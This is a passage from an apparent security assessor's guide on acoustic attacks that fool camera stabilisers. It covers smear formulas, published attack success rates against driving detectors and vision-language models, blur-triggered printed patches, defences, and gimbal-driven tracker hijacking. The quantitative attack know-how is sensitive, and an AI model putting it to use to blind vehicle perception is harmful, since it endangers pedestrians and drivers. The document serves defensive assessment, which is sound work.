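The two counts date from 2017 and 2018, and later evidence comes from individual products, so it is harder to say how newer sensors fare. Ji and colleagues made the gyroscope of a Samsung S20 (released in 2020) register a rotation of 0.5 radians per second, or about 29 degrees per second. In *TPatch* (2023), Zhu, Ji and colleagues again used sound to blur camera images, this time in outdoor driving tests. Barua and Al Faruque wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, designers still did not treat security as a basic requirement for the sensing parts. These cases don't show what share of current chips has the weakness. They do show that it persisted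 after the 2017 alert, so a recent manufacturing date is no reason to close a path in the inventory.

### From false motion to pixels

*Poltergeist* (Ji et al., 2021) models how the sensor's reading affects the image, assuming that the camera is still and the false reading stays constant during the exposure time T. The formulas below give the size of the smear but not its direction, with both the smear and the focal length f in pixels.

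A false sideways acceleration a makes the stabiliser act as though the camera had travelled a × T² / 2, the distance that anything covers in time T when it accelerates from rest. As with a shaking mount, the image of an object at distance u shifts by f / u times that distance, so

smear from sideways acceleration = f × a × T² / (2u)

A false acceleration towards or away from the scene makes the picture swell or shrink slightly. Points near the edge move most, and the centre stays where it is. For a point r pixels from the centre,

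smear from forward acceleration = r × a × T² / (2u)

A false roll, which is rotation about the line of sight, turns the picture through an angle ω × T, where ω is the false rate of rotation in radians per second. A point r pixels from the centre of rotation then moves along an arc:

smear from roll = r × ω × T

The 2021 model leaves out the other two rotations, pitch (nodding up and down) and yaw (turning left and right). Ji and colleagues explain that these rotations bring parts of the scene into the frame that the original photograph doesn't contain, so they couldn't simulate them from existing road images. Their reason concerns the simulation and gives no grounds for thinking that pitch and yaw are harmless. The missing relation is the one for a rotating mount, focal length times angle, and the angle is again ω × T:

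smear from pitch or yaw = f × ω × T

Distance has no effect on this smear or on the smear from roll.

### A pedestrian at 50 metres

Suppose a person 0.5 metres wide stands 50 metres from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. Their image is 2,000 × 0.5 / 50 = 20 pixels wide. We assume a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second, the value that Ji and colleagues reached on their phone, and a false acceleration of 10 m/s², about 1 g. The table gives the smear for a 10-millisecond exposure and for a 30-millisecond exposure, which a camera might need at night.

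| False motion | Smear at 10 ms | Smear at 30 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch or yaw, 0.5 rad/s | 10 pixels | 30 pixels |
| Roll, 0.5 rad/s, 1,000 pixels from the centre | 5 pixels | 15 pixels |
| Sideways acceleration, 10 m/s², scene at 50 m | 0.02 pixel | 0.18 pixel |
| Sideways acceleration, 10 m/s², scene at 2 m | 0.5 pixel | 4.5 pixels |
| Forward acceleration, 10 m/s², scene at 50 m, 1,000 pixels from the centre | 0.01 pixel | 0.09 pixel |

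The false yaw smears the person by half their width in the short exposure and by one and a half times their width in the long one. The false acceleration has no visible effect at this distance. Smearing the person by 10 pixels in 10 milliseconds would take a false acceleration of 5,000 m/s², about 500 g, and the worst chip in the *WALNUT* tests reached 7.9 g. For a driving camera with a stabiliser, the gyroscope matters far more than the accelerometer, although the largest count of vulnerable chips is for accelerometers.

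Acceleration matters at close range. In poor light, a warehouse robot's image of a shelf 2 metres away could smear by several pixels. The smear from acceleration grows with the square of the exposure time, so tripling the exposure makes it nine times larger, compared with three times for a rotation.

An assessor can compare a smear with the size of an object in one step. Dividing the pitch or yaw formula by the object's width in pixels, f × W / u, cancels the focal length:

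smear as a share of the object's width = ω × T × u / W

where W is the object's real width. For the person at 50 metres and a 10-millisecond exposure, this gives 0.5 × 0.01 × 50 / 0.5 = 0.5. At 10 metres the share falls to a tenth, and at 100 metres the smear equals the person's width. Under a given false rotation, small and distant objects lose their shape first. A longer lens doesn't help, because it enlarges the smear as much as the object.

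A car that takes a corner of 10 metres radius at 18 km/h also turns at 0.5 radians per second, and a camera without a stabiliser then smears the view by the same 10 or 30 pixels. Perception software already receives such images at many junctions, whether or not it handles them well. The car is slow there and the objects that matter are near, but acoustic injection could cause the same smear on a straight road at high speed, when the car must detect a person early enough to stop.

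### How far the 2021 simulations stayed within physical limits

Most of Ji and colleagues' evidence comes from simulated blur, so an assessor needs to know whether a real sensor could cause the same blur. Their method sets upper limits on the false acceleration and the false roll rate to represent what an attacker can physically achieve, but they give both limits only as symbols, without values.

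The paper's sample images show a straight smear of 15 pixels, a radial blur in which each point moves by a tenth of its distance from the centre, and a roll of 3 degrees. By a rough estimate, with the example camera, a scene at 50 metres and a 30-millisecond exposure, the straight smear would require a false acceleration of about 830 m/s² (85 g), and the radial blur about 11,000 m/s² (more than 1,000 g). The roll would require a false rotation of 1.7 radians per second, over three times the rate in the phone experiment. The sample images may show strong blurs so that readers can see them, and the simulated attacks may have used weaker ones.

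Straight smears are still realistic because another sensor can cause them. A false yaw of only 0.25 radians per second smears the example image by 15 pixels in 30 milliseconds. Rotation can't cause radial blur, however, because it doesn't enlarge the image. Simulation results that depend on strong radial blur at road distances therefore deserve little weight until someone produces that blur with a real camera.

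Zhu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2021 paper, later reported that attackers can't produce every simulated blur. On the gyroscopes they studied, the x and y axes (pitch and yaw for a camera on the back of a phone) resonate at the same frequency and respond together. The smear then runs along a line whose direction the attacker can't freely choose. This weakens attacks that need a precise pattern, such as those meant to make a detector report a particular object that isn't there. It does little to protect a machine whose detector misses objects under any strong smear.

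The acceleration formula could understate the danger because it assumes that the false movement starts from rest at the beginning of each frame. A stabiliser that added up the accelerometer's readings over time would carry speed over from one frame to the next. After one second of a false 10 m/s², it would respond as if to a movement at 10 metres per second, which would smear the person at 50 metres by 4 pixels in 10 milliseconds. Designers have good reason to prevent this build-up, because an accelerometer's normal errors would accumulate in the same way. The assessor can ask the supplier how long the stabiliser adds up accelerations before it resets or fades them out.

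### A blurred frame as an average of shifted copies

The formulas give the length of the smear. To see what it does to an object, Ji and colleagues treat the blurred frame as the average of many sharp copies, each in the position that the image had at one moment of the exposure:

blurred pixel = average of the sharp image's values at all the positions that passed over that pixel

Suppose the person in the example is an evenly bright shape 20 pixels wide against a dark background. A 10-pixel smear spreads the shape over 30 pixels. The middle 10 pixels keep their full contrast, and the edges become ramps 10 pixels wide. A 30-pixel smear spreads the shape over 50 pixels, and its brightest part reaches only two-thirds of the original contrast, because the person covered each pixel for at most 20 of the 30 steps. Once the smear is longer than the object is wide, the whole object loses contrast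 with its background, in addition to its outline blurring.

The spacing of the copies and the way they are averaged both affect the accuracy of a simulation. The copies must lie no more than about one pixel apart, so a 30-pixel smear needs at least 30 of them. With fewer, sharp details turn into a row of ghost images that no real camera would record. The averaging should also use amounts of light, but ordinary image files store brightness on a compressed scale, where half the light of a white pixel has a value of about 186 out of 255. Averaging the file values of a black and a white pixel gives 128, which is too dark. Zhu and colleagues convert the values to light before averaging and convert them back afterwards. The 2021 formula omits this step, so it would make the streaks from headlights and traffic lights fainter than they should be.

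### Shaking mounts and loose lenses

The same geometry applies to paths without an inertial sensor. A bracket that rocks through a total angle of 0.1 degrees, or 0.00175 radians, shifts the example image by 2,000 × 0.00175, or about 3.5 pixels. If the pixels are 3 micrometres wide, a loose lens that slides 10 micrometres from side to side shifts the image by just over 3 pixels.

At 200 vibrations a second, a 10-millisecond exposure contains two full cycles, so the image sweeps back and forth over the same few pixels. A longer exposure adds more sweeps but doesn't lengthen the smear. For fast vibration, the assessor should therefore use the full travel of the image from one side to the other as the smear length and ignore the exposure time, unless it is shorter than about half a cycle. Below that limit, which is 2.5 milliseconds here, a shorter exposure does reduce the smear.

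False gyroscope readings can behave in the same way when their alias is fast. If the false rotation swings between +0.5 and −0.5 radians per second and completes one cycle during a 10-millisecond exposure, the image travels about 3 pixels, instead of the 10 it would travel at a constant 0.5 radians per second. The formula f × ω × T gives the worst case for a given peak rate, so it is useful when an assessor knows how strong the false reading can be but not how quickly it varies.

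### Where the model departs from real cameras

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes ideal compensation, in which the stabiliser moves exactly opposite to the reported motion, and that real stabilisers are more complicated. A lens has inertia, so it only partly follows fast commands. Many stabilisers also treat a long, steady rotation as a deliberate pan and gradually stop correcting it. Both properties would make the real smear shorter than the calculated one.

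The lens can also reach the end of its travel. The example camera has pixels 3 micrometres wide and a focal length of 6 mm, so a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second moves the image at 3 mm per second. If the lens can travel 0.1 mm to each side, it reaches its stop after about 33 milliseconds. The 30-pixel smear in the night exposure just fits into that travel. Once the lens reaches the stop, the picture stays still until the stabiliser returns the lens to the centre, so a constant false rotation can spoil one frame and leave the next ones sharp. A reading that swings back and forth can reverse the lens before it reaches the stop, and the smearing then continues from frame to frame. The assessor should ask for the maximum travel of the lens or image sensor and convert it into pixels, because the smear in a single frame can't exceed the full distance between the stops.

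An electronic stabiliser moves finished frames, so the time between frames replaces the exposure time in the calculation. At 30 frames a second, a false yaw of 0.5 radians per second shifts each frame by 2,000 × 0.5 / 30, or about 33 pixels, relative to the one before. These shifts add up until they use up the margin the software keeps for corrections.

Row-by-row readout adds a distortion that the 2021 model leaves out. If the camera takes 20 milliseconds to read a frame, a steady false yaw of 0.5 radians per second moves the image by 20 pixels during the readout, and a vertical post that fills the frame leans by 20 pixels. A person at 50 metres is about 68 pixels tall in a frame of 1,080 rows, so they lean by little more than 1 pixel. The distortion matters more for large, near objects and for software that measures the position of lane markings. A false reading that changes during the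 readout can also blur the rows by different amounts, leaving one part of the picture sharp and another smeared.

When a camera merges several exposures, false rotation can blur dark areas more than bright ones. The same rotation might smear a 30-millisecond exposure by 30 pixels and a 1-millisecond exposure by 1 pixel. The merged image takes its dark areas mainly from the long exposure and its bright areas mainly from the short one. Headlights could then look sharp while a pedestrian in dark clothing has almost disappeared, so an engineer who checked only the lights would miss the blur.

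Because of these departures, a measured smear is more useful than a calculated one if the assessor has the camera. Zhu and colleagues measured the smear without a model of the stabiliser. They took a clear picture and a blurred picture of a scene, then had a computer search for the pattern of shifted copies of the clear picture that best reproduced the blurred one. That pattern gave them the length and direction of the smear. The method works equally well for natural vibration, using one picture of a test chart taken with the machine switched off and another taken with its engine or rotors running. The assessor should repeat the measurement at the longest exposure the camera uses.

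## Measure the errors of the object detector

The assessor has to run the product's own detector on blurred images and count the errors, because the length of a smear doesn't show whether the software will still find a pedestrian. One detector may recognise a person through blur that causes another to fail, and the same detector may miss a person yet find the truck beside them. Published results range from almost no loss to total failure, largely because researchers chose the blur in different ways.

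### Simulated blur, chosen to do harm

Ji and colleagues first simulated the attack in software. They drew 200 photographs at random from each of two public driving datasets, BDD100K and KITTI, and blurred them according to their model of a deceived stabiliser. They then ran five object detectors on the blurred images. Four were research models trained on everyday photographs (YOLO V3, V4 and V5, and Faster R-CNN), and the fifth came from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The researchers focused on six classes: person, car, truck, bus, traffic light and stop sign. Apollo's detector doesn't report the last two.

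In each attempt, a program tested blurs to find one that caused the intended error, using only the detector's labels and confidence scores. The attack success rate here is the share of attempts in which the search succeeded. It shows whether a harmful blur exists within the limits of the model, not how often a blur of a given length causes an error.

Hiding succeeded in 100% of attempts for every detector and class. The results for creating and altering depended on how specific the goal was. The table shows the range across the detectors and the two image collections.

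| Goal | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|
| Any class at all | 69.5–97.9% | 67.0–99.6% |
| A broad set of classes that would affect driving | 68.5–96.9%, mean 87.9% | 82.2–98.2%, mean 95.1% |
| One class chosen in advance | 16.6–46.2% | 16.6–34.1% |

For altering, the middle row covers changes such as a car becoming a bird or a fire hydrant becoming a person. The paper's summary gives the two means as averages for all five detectors, but they are averages for the four research models. Apollo's detector reports almost nothing outside the classes that matter for driving, so the researchers didn't run the broad-set test on it.

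Attempts to create a car succeeded in 57.5 to 90.5% of cases, and attempts to create a stop sign in 0.5 to 16.5%. A smeared patch of road is probably easier to mistake for a car than for a stop sign. Because success varied so much by class, averages over different sets of classes are not comparable. Apollo's detector had the highest average for creating a chosen class, but Ji and colleagues point out that its average leaves out the two classes that are hardest to create. In the altering tests, Apollo's detector labelled a person as a car in 75.0% of attempts on BDD100K images and 70.2% on KITTI images.

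The hiding rate covers only objects that the detector found in the clear photograph. On the same 200 BDD100K images, YOLO V3 found 741 objects of interest and YOLO V5 found 1,708. YOLO V3's hiding rate therefore excludes the many objects it missed from the start, although they matter just as much to a driver.

Ji and colleagues also sorted the BDD100K images by type of street, weather, time of day and resolution, and repeated the attacks on Faster R-CNN. The success rates changed little. Creating and altering objects worked slightly less often at night, which they attribute to the many dark pixels in night images. The paper gives identical group sizes for weather and for time of day (103, 64 and 33 images), which looks like a copying error. The comparison concerns the content of the photographs, so it doesn't show what happens when a real camera lengthens its exposure in the dark and the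 same false motion causes a longer smear.

### The same attack in a moving car

For the road test, Ji and colleagues mounted a Samsung S20 phone in an Audi Q3, placed a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from it and drove through a city at 20 to 30 km/h. Before each attack they took a clear picture, which a remote server used to work out a suitable blur. Once the sound was stable, they recorded a five-second video of 150 frames. They did this for three types of error in four places, which gave 12 videos and 1,800 frames, and ran Faster R-CNN on all of them. The attack success rate is the share of frames with the intended error.

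| Place | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | Person: 98.1% | Truck: 17.1% | Car to bus: 81.4% |
| City crossroad | Car: 100% | Bus: 75.7% | Car to boat: 54.4% |
| Tunnel | Car: 100% | Truck: 43.9% | Traffic light to person: 15.0% |
| Campus road | Car: 95.2% | Person: 37.9% | Car to person: 21.7% |
| Mean | 98.3% | 43.7% | 43.1% |

Creating and altering seem to work about half as well on the road as in the simulation, in large part because every road attack aimed at one named class. The fair comparison is therefore with the last row of the simulation table, which gives the rates for one chosen class. For Faster R-CNN, these were 37.9% and 40.9% for creating and 20.5% and 30.6% for altering, and the road results are no lower. However, the researchers chose the road goals themselves and may have chosen ones that suited the scene.

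The road test was also harder because one blur had to keep working for five seconds while the car moved and the scene changed, whereas the simulation gave each photograph its own blur. A blur that makes a certain patch of tarmac look like a bus may stop working a few metres further on. The success rate for hiding objects stayed near 100%, probably because almost any strong blur is enough to hide them. Real stabilisers also follow false motion less exactly than the simulation assumes.

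Neighbouring frames of one video are almost identical, so the 1,800 frames amount to only 12 observations, four for each type of error. The road results also don't include the error rate of the same phone and detector on the same streets without the acoustic interference, so Faster R-CNN could have made some of the errors anyway, especially the wrong labels.

Ji and colleagues did not attack the built-in camera of a real autonomous vehicle, which they name as a limitation. Their phone combined an optical and an electronic stabiliser, they ran Apollo's detector only in simulation, and no driving software acted on the road images. The 98.3% is good evidence for a robot or vehicle that uses a phone-like stabilised camera near a sound source, but weak evidence for a car with unstabilised cameras.

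### Lane detectors

Vehicles also use cameras to follow lane markings. *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2024) extends the attack to this task. The paper is a journal version of the 2021 work and first appeared online in November 2023. It reports that the attack is effective against two lane detectors, UFLD and LaneAF, as well as the original five object detectors. The abstract gives no success rates, so an assessor can tell that lane detection needs its own test but not how large the errors are.

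With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the example camera shows a lane marking 15 centimetres wide as 6 pixels wide from 50 metres away. A sideways smear of 10 pixels spreads the marking over 16 pixels and leaves at most 60% of its contrast. The smear also moves the middle of the marking by 5 pixels, or about 12 centimetres on the road. A smear along the marking hardly changes it. A lane test therefore needs several smear directions, and the assessor should record the sideways error in centimetres as well as whether the detector found the marking.

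### A printed patch that needs the blur

In *TPatch*, Zhu and colleagues combined blur with a printed pattern. Researchers have long known that certain printed patterns can mislead a detector, but these affect every passing vehicle, so somebody is likely to notice them. The *TPatch* pattern has almost no effect in a sharp image, but it misleads the detector when the image smears by about a set length in about a set direction. An attacker could therefore affect a single vehicle by directing sound at it. One version of the patch is a free-standing board, 60 centimetres square, which the detector reports as a stop sign. Another is a sticker that makes the detector miss a real stop sign.

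In simulation, the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the error occurred with the blur and not without it. On average over three detectors, hiding succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and creating in 91.9%. Altering, which they tested on eight programs that label whole images, succeeded in 85.7%. Success rates again varied widely around these averages. With one of the eight programs, altering succeeded in over 99% of attempts when the intended label was "traffic light" and in 0.04% when it was "trolleybus".

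For the road test, they mounted a phone on the front of a small research vehicle, with the sound source about 5 centimetres from the phone in the standard set-up. The vehicle drove towards the patch at 5 km/h on closed roads, from about 15 metres away to within 1 or 2 metres. Each approach gave about 300 frames. The researchers reported the share of frames with the intended error in the best stretch of consecutive frames.

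| Detector under attack | Error | Best 50 frames | Best 100 frames | Best 150 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one the patch was made for | Hiding | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The one the patch was made for | Creating | 100% | 96.0% | 86.4% |
| A different one | Creating | 85.3% | 71.8% | 64.2% |

The 86.4% is the average of 64.0% for Faster R-CNN, 95.3% for YOLO V5 and 100% for YOLO V3. When a patch made for one detector was used against another, the success rate for hiding a sign still reached 98.3% over 150 frames. The success rate for creating a sign depended on the pair of detectors and fell as low as 20.0%. An attacker who doesn't know the vehicle's detector would therefore have only slightly less success hiding a sign but might have much less success creating one.

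This measure favours the attacker because it counts only the best half of each approach. The slow speed also helps the attacker. At 5 km/h, a vehicle covers about 7 metres in 150 frames, while at 50 km/h it covers the same distance in half a second, or 15 frames. The researchers tested up to 15 km/h and found lower rates over 150 frames at that speed, because the camera recorded fewer frames.

Zhu and colleagues also filmed a stop sign without any patch under a similar level of sound, a control that matters more to an assessor than the patch itself. The blur alone hid the sign in only 3.3% of the best 150 frames, or about five frames. The rate in the earlier road test was 98.3%, but that test hid people and cars in traffic, with a blur that a computer had selected for the scene. A stop sign at 15 metres or less is large for its distance, with strong contrast and a shape that few other objects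 share. By the formula for smear as a share of an object's width, a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second and a 10-millisecond exposure smear a 75-centimetre sign at 15 metres by only a tenth of its width. Hiding rates measured for one class and distance can't be used for others.

Ordinary driving rarely triggered the patch. In tests of vehicle speed and road surface, false triggers averaged at most 2.2% over 150 frames. A test drive past such a patch would therefore most likely reveal nothing unusual. To cover this threat, an assessor has to include printed patterns in the tests with deliberate sound as well as in the tests of normal driving.

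### How current detectors cope with natural blur

The five detectors in the 2021 study are now old, and newer ones might resist blur better. Most recent measurements use natural motion blur, which researchers add to test images at fixed or random strengths. Researchers usually report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it makes false detections.

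Many of these studies test 3D detectors, which combine several cameras around the car to estimate where each object is on the road. The largest comparison is *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024). It scores models with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. Averaged over three strengths of motion blur, the camera-only models scored between 46% and 71% of what they scored on clear images.

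| Model | Sensors | Clear images | Motion blur | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse4D | Cameras | 0.544 | 0.251 | 46% |
| DETR3D | Cameras | 0.422 | 0.266 | 63% |
| SOLOFusion (long) | Cameras | 0.485 | 0.346 | 71% |
| BEVFusion | Cameras | 0.412 | 0.279 | 68% |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 0.714 | 0.698 | 98% |

Sparse4D had the best score of these camera-only models on clear images and the worst under blur, so a buyer who compared them only on clear images would have picked the one most affected by vibration.

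Lidar accounts for most of the good score in the last row. BEVFusion scores 0.693 with lidar alone, so the blurred cameras add almost nothing. The test also used undisturbed lidar data, but a vibrating roof rack would shake the lidar too. Lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so a good overall score doesn't rule out failures in tasks that only the camera can do.

Newer models show the same spread. In *OnlineBEV* (2025), motion blur lowered the mAP of one multi-camera detector by 10.5 points, to 32.2, and that of another by only 4.8 points, to 39.6. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that two camera-only detectors scored 11 and 20 under motion blur, while five that combined cameras with lidar scored 56 to 74. The best of the five lost only about one point compared with clear images, which the paper attributes to its use of eight successive frames. That explanation requires some of the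 frames to be sharp, but all eight may be blurred when sound disturbs the camera for several seconds. *MambaFusion* uses a benchmark named nuScenes-C with 20 kinds of disturbance, while the 2024 comparison uses the same name for a set with eight, so scores from the two shouldn't be compared directly.

Detection performance depends largely on how strong the blur is. *Robust Onion* (2026) tested detectors that look for any object a user names in words. They lost little performance under motion blur, which the paper attributes to the blur being mild. In *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a study of surveillance images, the Deformable-DETR detector's score fell to about a third at the strongest of five blur levels. Real vibration can also be mild, as in the Los Alamos webcam test, where YOLO11's detection rate fell by nearly 10%.

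These results are consistent with the 100% hiding rate in simulation because the benchmarks measure a typical blur, while Ji and colleagues searched for a harmful one. Suppose that any one blur has a 10% chance of hiding a certain car. If the chances were independent, a program that tried 40 blurs would find one that works in 98.5% of cases (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). Similar blurs have similar effects, so the real figure would be lower, but a detector can do well on average and still fail in almost every case against somebody who can choose the blur. A benchmark score is therefore evidence of how a detector handles rough roads and engine vibration, but weak evidence of how it handles a capable attacker, although a real attacker can't produce every blur that a program can try.

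### Vision-language driving models

Some developers now use vision-language models for driving. These models take images and a text question, such as which objects are moving, and answer in text. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models, two of them built for driving, on images smeared sideways by 15 to 34 pixels. That is about the length of the night-time smear in the pedestrian example.

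On questions from French driving-theory tests, the blur lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points. On questions about the objects in a scene, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 44.2% for Alpamayo, Nvidia's driving model, and from 44.5% to 39.8% for the general model LLaVA-OneVision, but rose from 35.3% to 36.3% for the driving model DriveFusionQA.

A small drop in score may mean that the model copes with blur, or that it barely uses the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models under 15 kinds of disturbance, including motion blur, and also with no image. The models often gave plausible answers without an image and scored about as well as with one. One cause was that the correct answer about the car's next movement was "going straight" in about 78.6% of cases in the data set the researchers started from, so a model could score well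 by always giving that answer. The researchers balanced the answers in their own test. Mammen and colleagues, however, conclude that models still make some use of a degraded image. An assessor can check a given product by also testing it with blank images. The model is guessing if it scores no better on blurred images than on blank ones.

Blur can also make a model's uncertainty estimates less reliable, which matters because a driving system could use them to decide when to slow down. Mammen and colleagues measured how well the models' uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On questions about objects, blur lowered the general model Gemma's score from 63.5 to 57.8 and its accuracy from 38.0% to 34.6%. DriveFusionQA's score fell from 61.6 to 58.3 even though its accuracy rose. Xie and colleagues found that models mention a damaged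 image only when asked about it directly. A supplier's claim that its model can detect degraded images should therefore be tested on blurred images with ordinary driving questions.

### Whether hardening the detector helps

Ji and colleagues propose several ways to harden the detector, including training on harmful images, removing the blur before detection and requiring a higher confidence score. They didn't test any of these methods, but later work provides some evidence about them.

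Training on blurred images helps a model handle blur, at least blur like that in the training data. In *CAD2DMD-SET* (2025), a vision-language model that reads measuring instruments scored 95.2 out of 100 after training on 10,000 images, about a fifth of them blurred, and 88.9 after training on 10,000 sharp images. Reading instruments is very different from driving, but the comparison isolates the effect of the blurred images well. Training on disturbed images can have little effect on performance on clear ones. In the 2024 comparison of 3D detectors, adding disturbed images to one model's training changed its score on clear images from 0.422 to 0.424. Ji and colleagues expect that training against deliberate attacks would make a detector worse at handling new scenes, so a supplier should report scores on both disturbed and clear images.

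*Giving AI a Headache* goes further and calls such training ineffective against acoustic attacks, because the sound distorts the image while the camera is taking it. The paper doesn't test this argument, which is doubtful because a developer can record images from a vibrating camera and train on them. The better objection to such training is that an attacker may choose a blur that the training data doesn't cover.

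Removing blur before detection can greatly improve accuracy. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025), the detector YOLOv8 scored 50.8 mAP on images with motion blur. It scored 80.1 when a separate network restored the images first, and a version that linked restoration and detection in training reached 82.3. These were not driving images, and the training and test images had the same kind of disturbance. In *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* (2026), the detector RT-DETR scored 21.5 on blurred drone video frames and did better after deblurring.

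Deblurring software cannot recover detail from a frame if the blur has averaged it away. A 30-pixel smear replaces each pixel with the average of 30 neighbours, so stripes that repeat every 30 pixels become uniform grey. The software can only fill in what is likely, so it may remove a real object or draw one that isn't there. Video software can use detail from sharper frames nearby, but a steady false rotation may leave no sharper frames. The assessor also has to add the time deblurring takes to the vehicle's reaction time.

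Zhu and colleagues tested simpler changes to the input image as defenses against their patch, such as stronger compression, added noise and smoothing filters. Strong settings made the attack somewhat less successful but also lowered the detector's mAP on normal images. The researchers doubt that this loss would be acceptable in a self-driving system.

Raising the confidence threshold removes some false objects but also hides some real ones, as an early trial by Ji and colleagues illustrates. After a slight blur, YOLO V3 reported a person on an empty stretch of road with a confidence of 0.902. In another picture, a slight blur lowered its confidence in a real car from 0.997 to 0.919. A threshold of 0.95 would remove both the false person and the real car, but would keep a car that the detector mistook for a bus with a confidence of 0.99. An assessor should therefore accept a reduction in creating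 errors only if hiding errors are measured at the same threshold.

A system can also discard frames that are too blurred. *LOVON* (2025) does this with a simple sharpness measure on a legged robot, whose detector missed a visible target in many frames while the robot ran. Replacing each blurred frame with the last good one and smoothing the confidence scores raised the share of usable frames by 25%. The repeated frames contain no new information, however. A car at 72 km/h that reuses a frame for a sixth of a second has travelled more than 3 metres since the camera took it. The method suits a robot whose frames are blurred at some points in its stride and sharp at others. It is less suited to sound that lasts for seconds, because the last good frame keeps getting older.

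Mammen and colleagues tried enhancing the parts of an image that the model focuses on. This raised Alpamayo's accuracy on questions about objects by 7.3 points under motion blur and by 8.0 points on clear images, so the loss from blur did not shrink. Under the same blur, three of the other four models gained on some sets of questions and lost on others. To prove hardening, the supplier therefore has to show that the difference between clear and blurred images has shrunk, not just that accuracy under blur has risen.

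### What to record

An assessor should test the detector on images in which a person has labelled every real object. A test that used the detector's own output on clear images as the reference would ignore objects that the detector always misses. The images should come from the product's own camera where possible, with simulated blur for conditions that are hard to stage.

| Entry | What to write down |
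|---|---|
| Comparison run | Errors with the same camera, scene and threshold, but without vibration |
| Type of error | Hiding, creating or altering, and for altering the wrong label |
| Class | Separate counts for people, cyclists, vehicles, signs and lights |
| Distance | Separate counts for near, middle and far objects, with the limits in metres |
| Blur strength | Length and direction of the smear in pixels, and length as a share of the object's width |
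| Runs | Longest unbroken series of frames with the error, in frames and in seconds |

Separate counts matter because common classes dominate the overall error rate. Suppose a test contains 800 cars and 200 people, and the detector misses 16 cars and 64 people under vibration. The overall miss rate is 8%, but the detector misses 2% of the cars and 32% of the people. If most of the 64 stood more than 40 metres away, the rate for people would still not show that the misses were mostly at long range, which would matter at high speed.

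For deliberate interference, the assessor also needs a worst case. A simple way to estimate it is to apply the same set of blurs to every test image, for example five lengths in each of eight directions, up to the longest smear that the camera can produce. The average miss rate over all 40 blurs suits a comparison with natural vibration. The share of objects that at least one of the 40 hides shows how much an attacker could gain by choosing the blur well. If the attacker can't control the direction of the smear, the assessor can recalculate this share using only the directions that a test of the real camera has shown to be possible.

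Single images can't show how long an error lasts, so the assessor also needs video. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in half the frames of each of two clips, both 150 frames long and recorded at 30 frames a second. In one clip it misses the pedestrian in every other frame, and a tracker can probably bridge the gaps. In the other it misses the pedestrian in 75 frames in a row, so the pedestrian is absent from the object list for 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres. Both clips have a success rate of 50%, and the published road tests report shares of frames, so they don't distinguish these cases. The 17.1% for the false truck in the city lane amounts to about 26 frames, which could be scattered flickers or a continuous error of nearly a second.

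The assessor should also note how long the error takes to appear after the vibration starts and how long it lasts after the vibration stops, because the published road videos begin only once the sound has settled. Each record needs the detector's version and confidence threshold. A software update can change both, so the counts must be redone on the same images for each new version.

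## Check gimbal cameras, target tracking and robot navigation

Following a chosen target and working out the machine's own position both combine information from many frames. Either can fail even when the detector finds every object, so counting detector errors isn't enough to check them.

### When false motion turns the whole camera

A gimbal's controller runs the motors until the gyroscope in the camera housing reads zero. If sound adds a false rotation to the reading, the controller turns the camera at the same rate in the opposite direction. A stabilised lens can move only a fraction of a millimetre, but a gimbal can turn through many degrees, so an object can leave the frame.

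The exposure time determines how much of this movement appears as blur:

blur within a frame / shift between frames = exposure time / time between frames

At 30 frames a second and a daylight exposure of 1 millisecond, the blur within each frame is 3% of the shift between frames. If a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and its gimbal turns at 2.35 radians per second, the image shifts by 157 pixels between frames and blurs by about 5 pixels within each frame. That turning rate is the highest that Li and colleagues used for one of their gimbals in *Banshee*. With a 10-millisecond exposure at dusk, the blur grows to 47 pixels, so the detector tests still matter for gimbal cameras in poor light.

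Li and colleagues studied the gimbals of an industrial drone and a consumer drone, whose names they withheld at the manufacturer's request. The industrial drone's gimbal responded mainly in yaw. In their simulation it turned at up to 2.35 radians per second in yaw, 0.27 in pitch and 0.04 in roll. The consumer drone's gimbal reached 2.92 in pitch but only 0.21 in yaw, though these figures are less certain because the researchers measured its gimbal less fully. An assessor has to measure all three axes, because a test of yaw alone would have made the consumer drone look almost immune. Pointing the camera elsewhere doesn't help, as the industrial drone's gimbal responded almost identically in every orientation the researchers tried.

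### How a tracker attaches to the wrong object

Trackers match a target from one frame to the next in two main ways. A motion-based tracker such as SORT predicts where the target's box will be and picks the detected box that overlaps the prediction best. An appearance-based tracker such as SiamRPN compares image patches with a stored picture of the target, but only within a search area around its last position. Both rely on the target staying close to its previous position.

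Suppose a drone follows a person 15 metres away, and a second person walks 1.5 metres to one side. With the same camera, the two are 200 pixels apart. If the gimbal shifts the view by 157 pixels between frames, moving the second person towards the position where the tracker expects the target, the second person is then 43 pixels from that position and the real target is 157 pixels away. A tracker that picks the person nearest the expected position would switch to the second person. At 60 frames a second, the shift between frames is 78 pixels, so the real target is still nearer.

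This gives a rough screening rule. A switch between two neighbouring frames becomes possible when

false turning rate > frame rate × spacing / (2 × distance)

with the spacing between the two objects and their distance from the camera in the same unit. In the example the limit is 30 × 1.5 / 30, or 1.5 radians per second. The rule ignores the tracker's motion prediction and any drift over several frames, so a rate below the limit doesn't prove that a tracker is safe.

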